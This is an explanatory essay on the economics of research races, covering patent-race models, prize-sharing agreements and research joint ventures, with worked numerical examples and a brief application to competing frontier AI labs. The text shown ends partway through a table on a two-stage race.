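# Prize-sharing and research joint ventures as remedies for racing, from patent-race economics to frontier AI labs

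## What a research race is and what sharing the prize means

A research race is a competition in which the first laboratory to make a discovery takes all or most of its value. Economists have studied such races since the 1960s, mostly with patents in mind. In many of their models, the rivals spend more and hurry more than is good for them as a group, and sometimes more than is good for anyone. In one family of remedies, the rivals agree before anyone wins to split the winnings or do part of the research together. Since 2016, writers on artificial intelligence have applied these models to companies competing to build the most capable AI systems, where haste may also endanger people who have no stake in the race.

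Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, in perhaps the most famous patent race, according to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020). Bell got the patent, and few people now remember Gray. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977) that near-ties are unsurprising, because when a technical advance brings an invention within reach, many people may know it, and searchers with similar resources will arrive at about the same time. Each therefore has to fear coming second. Under the American rules Kitch described, an applicant needed only a version that worked, however badly, and a discoverer who filed late could lose the right to use his own discovery.

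Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, classes patent races as tournaments because they have winners and losers. In other kinds of research competition, a firm that makes slightly more effort lowers its costs slightly, whatever its rivals achieve. Real races are seldom pure tournaments, since losers can often imitate the winner. When they can, it no longer follows that the rivals spend too much on research.

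### Two firms and one patent

Suppose two firms want the same patent. The prize, V, is the profit the patent will bring its holder, which may be far less than the discovery is worth to society. Each firm has a success rate, h, which is its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. Economists usually call this the hazard rate. The expected waiting time is one divided by the success rate, so a firm with a rate of 0.2 a year needs five years on average. If two such firms succeed or fail independently, their combined rate is 0.4 a year, and the expected wait for the first success is two and a half years. The firms also value money less the later it comes. At a discount rate, r, of 5% a year, a dollar due in a year counts as about 95 cents today.

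One line puts these together:

value of the race to firm 1, before costs = h₁V / (h₁ + h₂ + r)

Firm 1 wins V at the rate h₁ while the race stays open. The rival's success rate and the discount rate are both in the denominator because they reduce firm 1's expected payoff. The rival may win first, and delay makes the prize worth less. With a prize of $100 million and the rates just given, a lab alone in the field can expect $80 million in present value. If a second lab joins, each can expect $44.4 million.

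Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and soon afterwards Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz built the earliest influential race models on roughly this basis. Vickers objected that such models capture little of what is distinctive about a race. Each firm chooses its effort once, so no firm speeds up or gives up along the way, and each firm's luck is independent of the others'. This independence matters a good deal, because a second firm adds almost nothing if it follows the same method as the first and the two would succeed or fail together.

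### Too little, too much, too early

The oldest argument is that markets produce too little research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons. Research is risky, and investors can shed only part of the risk. Information can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost, so any price that rewards the inventor also keeps some users away. And the inventor can charge for only part of what others learn. For example, someone who finds that a certain metal resists high heat might, with a strong patent, charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But a patent law that also charged inventors who used the finding as a reason to test chemically related metals would be unworkably complex.

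Even with a perfect patent, the inventor of a large invention earns less than it is worth. Arrow imagined an inventor who can charge a competitive industry any royalty. Suppose, for illustration, that an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $8. The inventor charges $2 a unit, the price stays at $10, and he collects the whole gain. Now suppose the cost falls to $1 instead, and a monopolist with that cost would make the most profit at a price of $6. The inventor charges $5, the price drops to $6, and buyers save $4 on every unit they would have bought anyway.

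The social return on research and development (R&D) may be much higher than the private return. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, cite an estimate that in 1981 the social return was about double the private return in chemicals and non-electrical machinery, and about ten times the private return in scientific instruments. On that estimate, the difference came from spillover, the part of one firm's research result that rivals can use without paying.

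Arrow's inventor, however, has no rival. Competition between inventors creates an opposing force, which economists know from fishing. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people call overexploitation of the sea to the fact that its resources yield no economic rent, or income beyond the cost of earning it. Because nobody owns the fishery, a skipper deciding whether to go out counts the fish he will catch but ignores that others would have caught some of them.

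The same thing happens in the example above if a lab costs $30 million to set up. One lab alone expects a profit of $50 million. A second lab can expect a return of $44.4 million, so it enters. Together the two labs can expect $88.9 million, only $8.9 million more than one lab could, so the other $35.5 million of the second lab's return is money the first lab would otherwise have expected to earn. A third lab would expect $30.8 million and would enter too. The three labs would then have spent $90 million for a combined expected return of about $92 million, leaving a joint profit of a little over $2 million instead of the $50 million possible with one lab.

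The comparison with fishing is imperfect because each extra lab brings the discovery nearer, while an extra boat on an exhausted ground adds nothing to the total catch. The expected wait falls from five years with one lab to two and a half years with two, and to twenty months with three. Repeating another lab's work is wasteful only when it adds too little to the chance or speed of success. Arrow thought it important to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in.

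Yoram Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) raised a different worry, that rivalry brings innovations too early. As the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz retells the argument in *Patent Auctions*, the cost of an innovation stays constant while demand for it grows, so an inventor with no rival would do well to wait and earn interest on his money in the meantime. An inventor with rivals can't wait, because anyone who holds out for a larger profit loses to someone who will settle for a smaller one. The innovation therefore arrives as soon as it breaks even.

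Suppose an innovation costs $100 million, its yearly benefits grow by 5% a year forever, and the interest rate is 10%. The project breaks even if it is launched when the benefits reach $5 million a year. But delaying it by a year at that point would save $10 million in interest and forgo only $5 million in benefits. A sole owner would therefore wait about fourteen more years, until the benefits reached $10 million a year, and would gain $25 million by waiting, discounted to the break-even date. Racing eliminates that gain by bringing the innovation forward to the break-even date, because a firm can profit greatly from being first even when society loses from the earlier launch.

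This conclusion assumes that the inventor captures the full social benefit, which Barzel acknowledged was a strong assumption. If the inventor captures only part of the benefit, the innovation may come too late instead, so the net effect of racing and incomplete capture is indeterminate. Abramowicz thinks the evidence of spillovers is strong enough to count delay as a social cost in most cases. That seems right for ordinary inventions, provided that outsiders benefit from them. If an early discovery would harm outsiders, the spillover is a reason to favour delay.

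In a footnote, Barzel also proposed granting or auctioning the exclusive right to an innovation before anyone spends money on it. This would prevent a race, as single ownership does for an oil pool. Kitch replied that the patent system already works this way because it grants broad claims early, much as the law of the American West gave a prospector the sole right to develop his mineral find. Abramowicz reports that critics answered that early claims only make the race happen sooner, as a race to claim.

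### Five remedies that rivals can arrange themselves

Firms can try to reproduce by contract some of what a single owner would do, within the limits of antitrust law and without waiting for the state to appoint an owner. Five such arrangements are easy to confuse.

| Remedy | What the rivals share | When they agree | Which incentive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-sharing agreement | The winner's profit | Before the discovery | The reward for winning rather than losing |
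| Research joint venture | Results, and usually costs and plans | Before the discovery | The reasons to duplicate work and to hold back for fear of spillovers |
| Cap on research budgets | A promise of restraint | Before the discovery | None, apart from any penalty for breaking the cap |
| Licensing | Use of the finished result, for a fee | After the discovery | The value of winning and the cost of losing |
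| Merger | Everything, including sales | Usually before the discovery | All rivalry between the parties |

A prize-sharing agreement gives the losers part of the winner's prize and leaves each lab to run its own research. If the loser's share is s, the winner of a two-lab race keeps (1 − s)V and the loser receives sV, so the advantage of winning shrinks from V to (1 − 2s)V. With an equal split, the advantage disappears, and a lab cares only about when the discovery comes. In the two-lab example, a lab that shuts down its research without an agreement gives up an expected $44.4 million. With an equal split, it would still collect half of the other lab's expected winnings of $80 million, so its own research would add only $4.4 million. That research costs $30 million, so the lab will stop. But each lab would rather be the one that stops, because the lab that continues pays the whole $30 million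 for half of the prize.

A research joint venture addresses that problem by making the research itself part of the agreement. Rivals carry out or coordinate research together, and all of them get the results. Katz and Ordover list several forms, including a separate company that the partners own jointly, a consortium for broad basic research, and an investment by market leaders in an independent start-up. They also count looser arrangements as cooperation in advance. Firms may promise each other free licences to whatever they discover, which shares results but not costs, or let their researchers talk to each other. The two labs in the example could jointly run one laboratory, paying $15 million each.

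Partners in a venture, though, receive knowledge, whereas the loser under a prize-sharing agreement receives money. If the partners sell competing products, each can use the knowledge against the other, and their customers may end up with much of the prize. This is why Katz and Ordover call it simple-minded to assume that cooperation raises research spending. Cooperation may well raise spending where spillovers are the main problem, because the partners commit to paying for research before any of it can leak. But where one firm's research mainly hurts its rivals' sales, a venture that takes the damage into account will do less research.

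A cap on research budgets does not reduce the winner's prize, so every party still wants to win as much as before. Each therefore has a reason to exceed the cap secretly or to compete in ways it does not cover. Pacing agreements between frontier AI labs would be caps of the same type, but they would limit how fast the labs develop more capable models instead of how much they spend.

Licensing comes too late to save what the losers have already spent, but the prospect of it can still affect the race. A winner who can sell licences has more to gain, while a firm that expects to buy one cheaply has less reason to do its own research. Licences are also hard to sell because, as Arrow pointed out, a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Katz and Ordover add that rivals could harm consumers by signing dummy licences that transfer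 no knowledge and using the royalties to keep prices high.

A merger is the most complete form of prize-sharing. The merged firm bears all the costs and keeps the whole prize, so it has no reason to rush or to have its laboratories duplicate each other's work. But it also has less reason to invent. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains from an invention only the difference between its new and old profits, whereas an inventor selling to a competitive industry has no old profits to lose. The merger also ends competition between the firms in products that may be unrelated to the race.

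### Good for the labs, good for everyone

The joint optimum is the research effort that maximises the labs' combined expected profit. The social optimum maximises the value to everyone, including consumers and bystanders. In the example, the joint optimum is one lab. The social optimum depends on the discovery's total value to society, which the example has not yet specified. If that value is $200 million, twice the prize, one lab is also best for society, and an agreement that closes the other two only removes waste. If it is $400 million, two labs are best. If it is $1 billion, three are best, the same number as in the unrestrained race. An agreement that cut the three to one would then raise the labs' joint profit by about $48 million but leave society as a whole, including the labs, about $63 million worse off.

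More elaborate models also show that what is best for the firms can differ from what is best for society. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) studied two firms that may enter a growing market, where the second to enter can imitate the first. The firms' combined value is highest when they neither race to enter first nor wait for each other to enter. Yet under some conditions, the level of patent protection that is best for society makes them race.

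Racing also makes patents expire earlier, a benefit that a count of laboratories does not include. A patent lasts for a limited time, so the earlier it is obtained, the earlier anyone may use the invention for free. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, considers this the main virtue of patent races, because consumers gain what the racers lose in monopoly profit. This makes Barzel's premature innovation look rather better, at least when racing leads to earlier patents rather than extra laboratories.

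The rivals' profits are therefore a poor guide to whether they should share, since sharing can raise those profits whether it does good or harm. Comparing sharing with no cooperation at all can also mislead. Katz and Ordover warn that this comparison attributes to agreements made in advance benefits that licensing might have brought anyway. Assessing a particular race requires determining when sharing removes waste and when it removes useful competition.

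## 1979 to 1987: the models in which rivals spend too much

In Loury's model, n identical firms seek the same invention. At the start, each firm pays a lump sum, x, for a success rate of h(x). A larger sum buys a higher rate, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The first firm to succeed takes the prize, V, and the others can't recover what they paid.

Let a be the combined success rate of a firm's rivals and r the discount rate. The firm can expect

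profit = Vh(x) / [a + h(x) + r] − x

The fraction is the two-firm formula for the value of a race, extended to any number of rivals. (Loury's winner actually receives a perpetual income, and V is what that income is worth on the day of the discovery.) The firm takes a as given and raises x until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected winnings:

Vh′(x)(a + r) / [a + h(x) + r]² = 1

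Here h′(x) is the extra success rate that one more dollar buys. Because the firms are identical, Loury looked for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount. Each then faces n − 1 rivals with the same success rate as its own, so a equals (n − 1)h(x), and the condition becomes

race: Vh′(x)[(n − 1)h(x) + r] / [nh(x) + r]² = 1

Now suppose that a single manager ran all n laboratories for their combined profit, nVh(x) / [nh(x) + r] − nx. The manager would stop raising x earlier, when

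joint optimum: Vh′(x)r / [nh(x) + r]² = 1

The racing firm's numerator has an extra term, (n − 1)h(x), which is its rivals' combined success rate. The term appears because part of what a firm gains by speeding up comes out of its rivals' expected winnings. The manager ignores that part, since it only moves money from one laboratory to another. At any level of spending, an extra dollar is therefore worth more to a racing firm than to the group, so every firm spends more than the joint optimum.

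Suppose one of the two laboratories racing for $100 million in the earlier example raises its success rate from 0.2 to 0.21 a year. Its expected winnings rise by about $1.21 million, but its rival's fall by $0.97 million, so the pair gains only $0.24 million. The first laboratory would pay up to five times what the improvement is worth to the pair.

### More rivals, and then too many

In Loury's equilibrium, when another firm joins a race that already has at least two, each firm spends less because its lump sum is less likely to pay off. But the firms' combined success rate still rises, so the discovery comes sooner on average. To prove this, Loury needed a stability condition that the other firms cut back only slightly when one firm spends a little more.

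How many firms enter depends on how productive a very small laboratory can be. If the first dollar of research spending adds the most to the chance of success and each later dollar adds less, a firm can always enter on a tiny scale and expect a profit, so the number of entrants has no limit. If a laboratory has to reach a certain size before it is very productive, only a finite number of firms enter, stopping when expected profit reaches zero.

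When the firms together earn nothing, there are too many of them, because any smaller number that leaves some profit would be better for the group. The firms are also too small. With so many rivals, it is unprofitable for each firm to grow to the size at which a dollar buys the most success. Fewer, larger laboratories could achieve the same combined success rate for less money. Loury called this excess capacity, by analogy with factories that run below their most economical output.

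Loury called his benchmark the social optimum, but he set aside the possibility that a discovery is worth more to society than to its owner. Under this assumption, the social optimum is the same as the joint optimum, the level of spending that is best for the firms as a group. Strictly, he proved only that racing firms spend more than this level, which may not be more than is good for society when a discovery also benefits others.

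### Monopolists who get in first

Loury's firms also have no existing business to protect. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied competition in research together with competition in the market for current products. They found that competition among sellers of the current product reduces innovation compared with monopoly, while competition among researchers increases it and can, but does not always, push it beyond the social optimum.

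As in Loury's model, each firm in this analysis chooses its research effort once. Dasgupta and Stiglitz mostly assumed that the laboratories' luck is independent, but they also considered the opposite case, in which the available research strategies succeed or fail together. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) later called both assumptions unsatisfactory extremes. Vickers studied intermediate cases and found that as the rivals' luck becomes more closely linked, fewer firms stay active, while research effort rises only under some conditions.

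Dasgupta and Stiglitz also showed that a monopolist may find it worthwhile to pre-empt its potential competitors and so remain a monopolist. This result holds only if luck plays no part in the race. Reinganum (1989), in *The Timing of Innovation Research Development and Diffusion*, likens such a race to a first-price auction in which the bids are dates. The more a firm spends, the sooner it will have the invention, and the earliest date wins.

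A monopolist might bid the most for a patent because it has more to lose than a newcomer has to gain. Suppose the monopolist earns $10 million a year and a newcomer could enter the market with a patented substitute, after which each firm would earn $4 million. The newcomer would pay up to $4 million a year for the patent. The monopolist would lose $6 million a year without the patent, so it would outbid the newcomer even if it never used the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery built a well-known model on this logic in 1982.

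Drew Fudenberg and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that pre-emption is impossible in Loury's race. A firm's past research there doesn't affect its present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead. In a race without luck, even the smallest advantage lets a firm pre-empt its rival, which stays out because it knows it would lose. The leader can then behave like a monopolist, with no need to hurry.

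Economists disputed how much of this holds once the models include luck again. Reinganum argued in 1983 that uncertainty might even reverse the conclusion. One possible reason is Arrow's point that a monopolist has existing profits to lose, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer. Gilbert and Newbery answered that the difference came from who moves first, not from uncertainty. Vickers reviewed the exchange and concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when firms must fix their research budgets at the start. He added that pre-emption is harder for several incumbents than for one, since each would like another to pay for it.

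His own models, some of them written with Christopher Harris, let the rivals react to each other during the race. In one, the winner is the first firm to complete a given number of research stages, each of which takes an uncertain amount of time. The firms compete hardest when they are level and close to the end. In a related model, where the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead, effort falls sharply as soon as one firm takes the lead. So Loury's race, with its constant full effort and resulting waste, probably describes a close contest better than a lopsided one.

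### Costs that stop when the race does

A laboratory doesn't usually pay for all its research on the first day. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, kept Loury's race but changed the way firms pay. Each firm has a fixed cost, F, at the start, and then a running cost of x a year until someone makes the discovery. Its expected profit is

profit = [Vh(x) − x] / [a + h(x) + r] − F

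The running cost is now in the numerator, so the rivals' success rate reduces it just as it reduces the prize. A fast rival makes a firm less likely to win, but also shortens the time the firm must keep paying.

This small change reverses Loury's finding about rivalry: a firm that faces more competition now spends more. To see why, write v for the value of still being in the race, leaving out the fixed cost, which the firm has already paid. A firm that makes the discovery gains V but gives up v, because the race is over. The firm therefore raises its running cost until

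(V − v)h′(x) = 1

When rivals become faster or more numerous, staying in the race is worth less, so winning now is worth more by comparison and the firm tries harder. In Loury's version, however, the firm decides how much to risk before the race starts, and strong rivals are a reason to risk less.

Lee and Wilde found that Loury's claim about excess capacity also depends on firms paying a lump sum. With running costs, a firm that makes any profit must be spending past the point where a dollar buys the most success, rather than short of it. Loury's other two conclusions hold either way. For a given number of firms, each spends more than the joint optimum, and free entry brings in too many firms.

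Rivals overspend in both models, but the models differ on how firms react to one another. If a competitor is removed, each remaining firm does more research under Loury's assumptions and less under Lee and Wilde's. Most laboratories pay salaries and electricity bills month by month, which favours Lee and Wilde's model, although a laboratory that has to commit to an expensive building or machine in advance fits Loury's better.

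### Two laboratories, worked through

A small example makes it possible to put sizes on all this. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a success rate, p, and pays a running cost of p²/2 a year until one of them succeeds. Doubling the rate therefore costs four times as much. There is no fixed cost, and the discount rate is 0.1, or 10% a year. If the laboratories choose p₁ and p₂, the race is worth this much to the first:

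v₁ = (p₁ − p₁²/2) / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.1)

At a rate of p, a small increase in the rate adds p times that increase to the yearly cost. By Lee and Wilde's condition, a racing laboratory raises its rate until p equals what it would gain by winning, which is 1 − v. Setting the two rates equal and substituting for v gives

1.5p² − 0.9p − 0.1 = 0

and so p is about 0.70. The expected wait for a discovery is 1/(2p), or 0.72 years. Each laboratory can expect a profit of 0.304.

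If the laboratories acted together, a discovery would end a project worth 2v to the pair. They would therefore raise p only until it equalled 1 − 2v, which gives

p² + 0.1p − 0.1 = 0

The joint optimum is a rate of 0.27 for each laboratory. The expected wait is then 1.85 years, and each laboratory's expected profit is 0.365, 20% more than in the race.

| Arrangement | Success rate of each laboratory | Expected wait (years) | Profit per laboratory | Combined profit |
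|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory alone | 0.36 | 2.79 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| Two laboratories at the joint optimum | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.365 | 0.730 |
| Two laboratories racing | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.304 | 0.608 |
| Three laboratories racing | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.191 | 0.572 |

Almost all the loss comes from cost. In the race, each laboratory expects to spend 0.162 in present value, about 0.105 more than the 0.057 it would spend at the joint optimum. The earlier discovery adds only 0.045 to its expected winnings, less than half of the extra spending.

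The waste comes from how fast the rivals work, not from having a second laboratory. Success costs more the faster a laboratory works, so two laboratories working slowly are worth more together (0.730) than one working a little faster (0.642). When the two race, they end up with less between them than one laboratory would have made without competition. Closing one of them would therefore help, though not as much as slowing both down.

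The last row of the table shows the effect Lee and Wilde discovered. Adding a third laboratory makes the other two speed up, from 0.70 to 0.81. If each laboratory instead paid p²/2 once, at the start, as in Loury's model, adding a third would slow the other two from about 0.50 to 0.46.

### When the race is too fast for everyone else

So far the example counts only the laboratories' profits. Suppose the discovery is worth W to society as a whole, including the laboratories, and that society discounts the future at the same 10%. The best success rate for society then satisfies

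p² + 0.1p = 0.1W

When the discovery's social value, W, is 1, the same as the prize, the best rate for society is the joint optimum of 0.27 per laboratory. When W is 2, the best rate is 0.40. It reaches the racing rate of 0.70 when W is about 5.5, so the race is too fast only when W is below that value. If the discovery is worth ten times the prize, the best rate is 0.95 and the race is too slow.

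A race that is too fast may still be better for society than the joint optimum, the pace that maximises the laboratories' combined profits. If these are the only options, society does better with the race once the discovery is worth more than about 2.4 times the prize. When it is worth between 2.4 and 5.5 times the prize, society would gain from a modest slowdown but lose from slowing to the joint optimum. Any arrangement that slows a race, including a loser's share, can slow it too much. But if the discovery harms outsiders enough to push W below the prize, even the joint optimum is too fast.

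The figure of 5.5 is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5% a year, the race is too fast for society until the discovery is worth about ten times the prize. At 20%, the threshold is only 3.3. A lower discount rate reduces what society gains from an early discovery but hardly weakens a laboratory's wish to beat its rival, so it strengthens the case for slowing down.

Real industries may well lie on both sides of the threshold, because the social returns that Katz and Ordover cite vary widely. The comparison is rough, since those figures are returns on spending, not values of single discoveries. Still, it suggests that we cannot tell from Loury's result whether the rivals in any given industry are doing too much research for the public good.

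### When parallel research is worth paying for

The example also leaves out one benefit of having rivals, which is that they can raise the chance of success. In all the models built on a constant success rate, someone eventually makes the discovery, and extra research only brings it forward. But many real projects fail altogether, and a second laboratory may succeed where the first does not. Pankaj Tandon argued in 1983 that parallel research is valuable for this reason.

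Dasgupta and Maskin asked whether competing laboratories choose the right portfolio of research projects. They agreed that society should usually want several projects at once, and should expect some to produce the same result, because the outcome of any one project is uncertain. To isolate the effect of winner-takes-all rewards, they removed the other likely causes of a poor choice. In their model, the number of laboratories is fixed at two, the winner collects the whole social value of its result, and only the better of the two results is useful.

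Even then, one distortion remains, because each laboratory wants to make the discovery itself, though it doesn't matter to society which one does. The biologist Peter Medawar thought that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not found the structure of DNA, somebody else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. That would have mattered little to the rest of the world but a great deal to Watson and Crick.

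Dasgupta and Maskin's model produces overspending of the kind Loury described. When one laboratory has invested heavily and is likely to do very well, society gains little from heavy investment by the other. The other may still have good reason to invest, because it wants to win.

Rivals also choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 1, which they split if both succeed. A well-known method has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and an unusual one that costs the same has a 30% chance, independently of the first. If both laboratories use the well-known method, they succeed or fail together, and each expects 0.25. A laboratory that switched to the unusual method would expect only 0.225, so neither switches. Switching would raise the chance that somebody solves the problem from 50% to 65%, but the gain would go to the other laboratory, which would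 more often succeed alone.

This distortion is the opposite of Loury's. The laboratories pay for two attempts and get the benefit of one, which is wasteful duplication. But the remedy is a different second project, which may cost more, since Dasgupta and Maskin assume in their main model that unusual projects are more expensive. A joint manager would keep both laboratories open and have one of them try the less obvious approach.

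Dasgupta and Stiglitz reported in 1980 that competition may lead to research that is too fast and takes too little risk, but Dasgupta and Maskin later found that it leads to too much risk in a large class of cases.

A simple example, with some figures added here, illustrates the reasoning behind the later result. One laboratory's result will be worth between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose a project with the same range or a riskier one that ranges from 3 to 6. Both projects average 4.5. Choosing the riskier project raises the rival's expected winnings by 0.28, but society, which gets the better of the two results, gains only 0.22. The other 0.06 is the first laboratory's loss, because it is now less likely to win when its own result is good. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the rival would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

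The two findings on risk can both hold, since each describes what can happen under particular assumptions. Dasgupta and Maskin's result, for example, depends on very good outcomes being likely enough. Given both findings, it is unwise to generalize that races are either reckless or timid.

Dasgupta and Maskin did not resolve whether competition leads to too much research overall. The pull towards expensive and risky projects suggests that it does, but the pull towards similar and therefore cheaper ones suggests otherwise. They thought the similarity of rivals' projects was probably the most important lesson of their work, and applied it to academics as well as to firms.

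### Learning from a rival's failures

Even whether rivals' research is too similar depends on the setting. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) studies two firms that can observe and learn from each other's research. Its example is Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had tried new ways of attacking the protein deposits that build up in patients' brains, without success. Some were considering a return to an established approach, which raises the level of a chemical messenger in the brain. When one company's trial fails, its competitors learn something about the new approach.

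In the model, the established method has a known success rate. The innovative method is either good, meaning faster than the established one, or useless, and its quality is the same for both firms. Each month without a breakthrough makes both firms more pessimistic about it. Suppose the established method succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year and the innovative one, if good, at 0.5. A firm that considered only its immediate chances would give up on the innovative method when the probability that it is good fell to 40%, since 40% of 0.5 is 0.2.

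If the two firms are equally capable, both work on the same method at the same time, the one most likely to succeed at that moment. They would do the same as a cartel maximising their joint profit, so the race causes no excess duplication, however the winner and loser divide the prize.

The result changes when one firm is better at using the innovative method. A cartel would take the weaker firm off that method early, because the weaker firm's failures discourage both firms and the cartel would rather leave the exploring to the stronger one. In a race, the weaker firm stays longer. If the winner's share of the prize is large enough, it stays even after its own chances would be better with the established method, because its failures lead the stronger firm to give up sooner. Das and Klein take Pfizer's withdrawal from Alzheimer's research in 2018, while its competitors continued, as a sign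 that real rivals differ in this way.

Their result doesn't refute Loury's, because they hold the amount of research constant and let the firms choose only the method, so neither firm can spend too much. The result shows that rivals working in parallel don't necessarily duplicate too much of each other's work, but it depends on the innovative method being good or bad for both firms alike. Das and Klein contrast it with a 2018 model by Wong, in which each firm has its own technology and may leave the race. In Wong's model, winner-takes-all rewards lead to too much experimentation if the firms begin with different chances of having a good technology.

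The other case in which Das and Klein find no excess duplication is when there is no patent protection, meaning that the winner and the loser each receive half of the prize. Unequal firms then behave as a cartel would, because neither cares which of them succeeds. But the expected wait for a breakthrough is shortest when the winner gets somewhat more than half, because under an equal split the weaker firm gives up on the innovative method too soon. With a discount rate of 5% and an established method that would take each firm five years on average, the winner's share that minimizes the wait is about 56%.

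## 1985 to 1987: what happens when the racers agree to share

In Das and Klein's model, where the amount of research is fixed, an equal split does little harm. When laboratories also choose how much research to do, a small share for the loser removes some of the waste of racing, but a large one gives each laboratory a reason to let the other do the work.

### How much the loser should get

Take the two laboratories from the worked example, which each pay p²/2 a year for a success rate of p and discount the future at 10%. Suppose they agree that whoever wins the prize, V, will hand a share s of it to the loser. The race is then worth this much to the first laboratory:

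v₁ = [(1 − s)Vp₁ + sVp₂ − p₁²/2] / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.1)

It collects the winner's part at the rate p₁ and the loser's part at the rate p₂. Making the discovery now brings in only (1 − s)V, so Lee and Wilde's condition, with v again standing for the value of still being in the race, becomes

p = (1 − s)V − v

A joint manager would stop at p = V − 2v. The two rates coincide when

sV = v

When one laboratory succeeds, its rival still loses v but now receives sV. If sV equals v, the rival loses nothing overall, which removes the harm that makes the racers overspend.

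The prize in the example is 1, and at the joint optimum the race is worth 0.365 to each laboratory. Payments between the two don't change their combined earnings at a given pace, so the loser's share should also be 0.365, or about 36%. Both laboratories then voluntarily choose a success rate of 0.27, and nobody has to inspect research budgets, as a cap would require. But the parties have to set the share correctly, and the correct share depends on their discount rate. It would be 40% at a rate of 5% and 32% at 20%.

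| Loser's share | Success rate of each laboratory | Expected wait (years) | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (winner takes all) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.608 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.657 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.697 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 1.48 | 0.724 |
| 36% (joint optimum) | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.730 |
| 50% (equal split) | 0.15 | 3.28 | 0.695 |

Sharing 20% of the prize achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible increase in the laboratories' profit and delays the discovery by less than five months. Going from there to the joint optimum delays it by another nine months and adds much less profit.

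Sharing the prize slows the race, which matters when other people are waiting for the discovery. The best share for the loser is about 24% if the discovery is worth twice the prize to society, and 46% if it is worth only half the prize, perhaps because it harms outsiders. If the social value is below 38% of the prize, even an equal split would leave the race too fast.

Stewart (1983), in *Noncooperative Oligopoly and Preemptive Innovation without Winner-Take-All*, studied rivals exploring for a valuable resource and found a single division of profits that leads them to explore at the rate a jointly managed cartel would choose. This division always gives the losers a share.

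### Waiting for the other laboratory to pay

If they split the prize equally, the two laboratories take 3.3 years on average to make the discovery, longer than the 2.8 years one laboratory would take without a rival. Each has a success rate of 0.15 a year. A discovery would give the pair a prize of 1 but end a race worth 0.695 to them, a gain of about 0.30. Each laboratory gets half of that gain, whichever one makes the discovery, but pays for all of its own research.

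The laboratories could fix this by splitting their research costs as well. A laboratory that worked faster would then pay half of the extra cost and receive half of the extra gain, so both would choose the joint optimum. But they would need a way to check each other's costs, which they don't need if they share only the prize.

In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008), Doraszelski derived the general condition from a race in which the loser can imitate the winner. The rivals do too much research if staying in the race is worth more to them than losing it, and too little if losing is worth more. In the first case, which he called a pre-emption game, a firm responds to a faster rival by speeding up. In the second, which he called a waiting game, it slows down because the rival has become more likely to produce an innovation it can imitate.

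In his winner-takes-all example, the prize is 0.23, the interest rate is 5%, and the firms expect to wait three years for a discovery. They would earn more together if they took nearly six. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, both firms receive 0.23, and they expect to wait almost seven years when four would be better for them. This second case describes imitation in a market with room for both firms, because the loser's payoff doesn't reduce the winner's. If the firms instead agreed to divide a fixed prize, each would receive less.

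Doraszelski also considered a government that sets the rewards itself. It could split the original prize, giving 0.158 to the winner and 0.073 (32%) to the loser, or it could cut the winner's reward to 0.112 and give the loser nothing. Both policies slow the firms to the pace that is best for them jointly, but each firm expects a profit of 0.073 with the loser's share and only 0.027 with the reduced prize, compared with 0.064 in the original race. Taxing the winner can therefore slow a race as much as sharing can, but the racers wouldn't arrange it themselves.

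Free-riding is worse when the loser receives the winning result instead of money. Silipo and Weiss (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in R&D with Uncertainty and Spillovers*, compared ordinary competition with a contract under which two firms choose their own research spending but must give each other any discovery. Suppose a firm would earn 10 if it alone had the invention and 4 if both firms had it, and its rival has a 50% chance of success. Under competition, success is worth 7 on average. Under the contract, the firm's own success matters only if the rival fails, in which case it brings in 4, so it is worth 2 on average.

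Silipo and Weiss found that firms spend less under such a contract than in competition, unless rivals can copy everything anyway. A shared research facility led to more research and higher profits than an agreement only to exchange results. Research usually rose further when the firms also set their spending jointly.

### A race in two stages

In the race described so far, no laboratory can be ahead. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), Grossman and Shapiro split Lee and Wilde's race into two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development. A firm must finish the first stage before starting the second. The first stage earns nothing by itself, and the prize goes to the first firm to finish both. At every moment, each firm knows how far its rival has got and chooses a success rate or drops out. Grossman and Shapiro acknowledged that real firms learn of their rivals'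 progress with a delay, but they could not yet model this.

One solves the race by working backward from the end. Once both firms have finished the first stage, they are in Lee and Wilde's race, whose value is already known. From that value, one can work out what a follower would gain by catching up and what the leader would lose, then how much effort each makes, and finally how much effort both firms make at the start.

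With the example's figures in each stage, and a prize of 1 at the end, the solution is as follows.

| State of the race | First laboratory's success rate | Second laboratory's success rate | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished the first stage | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
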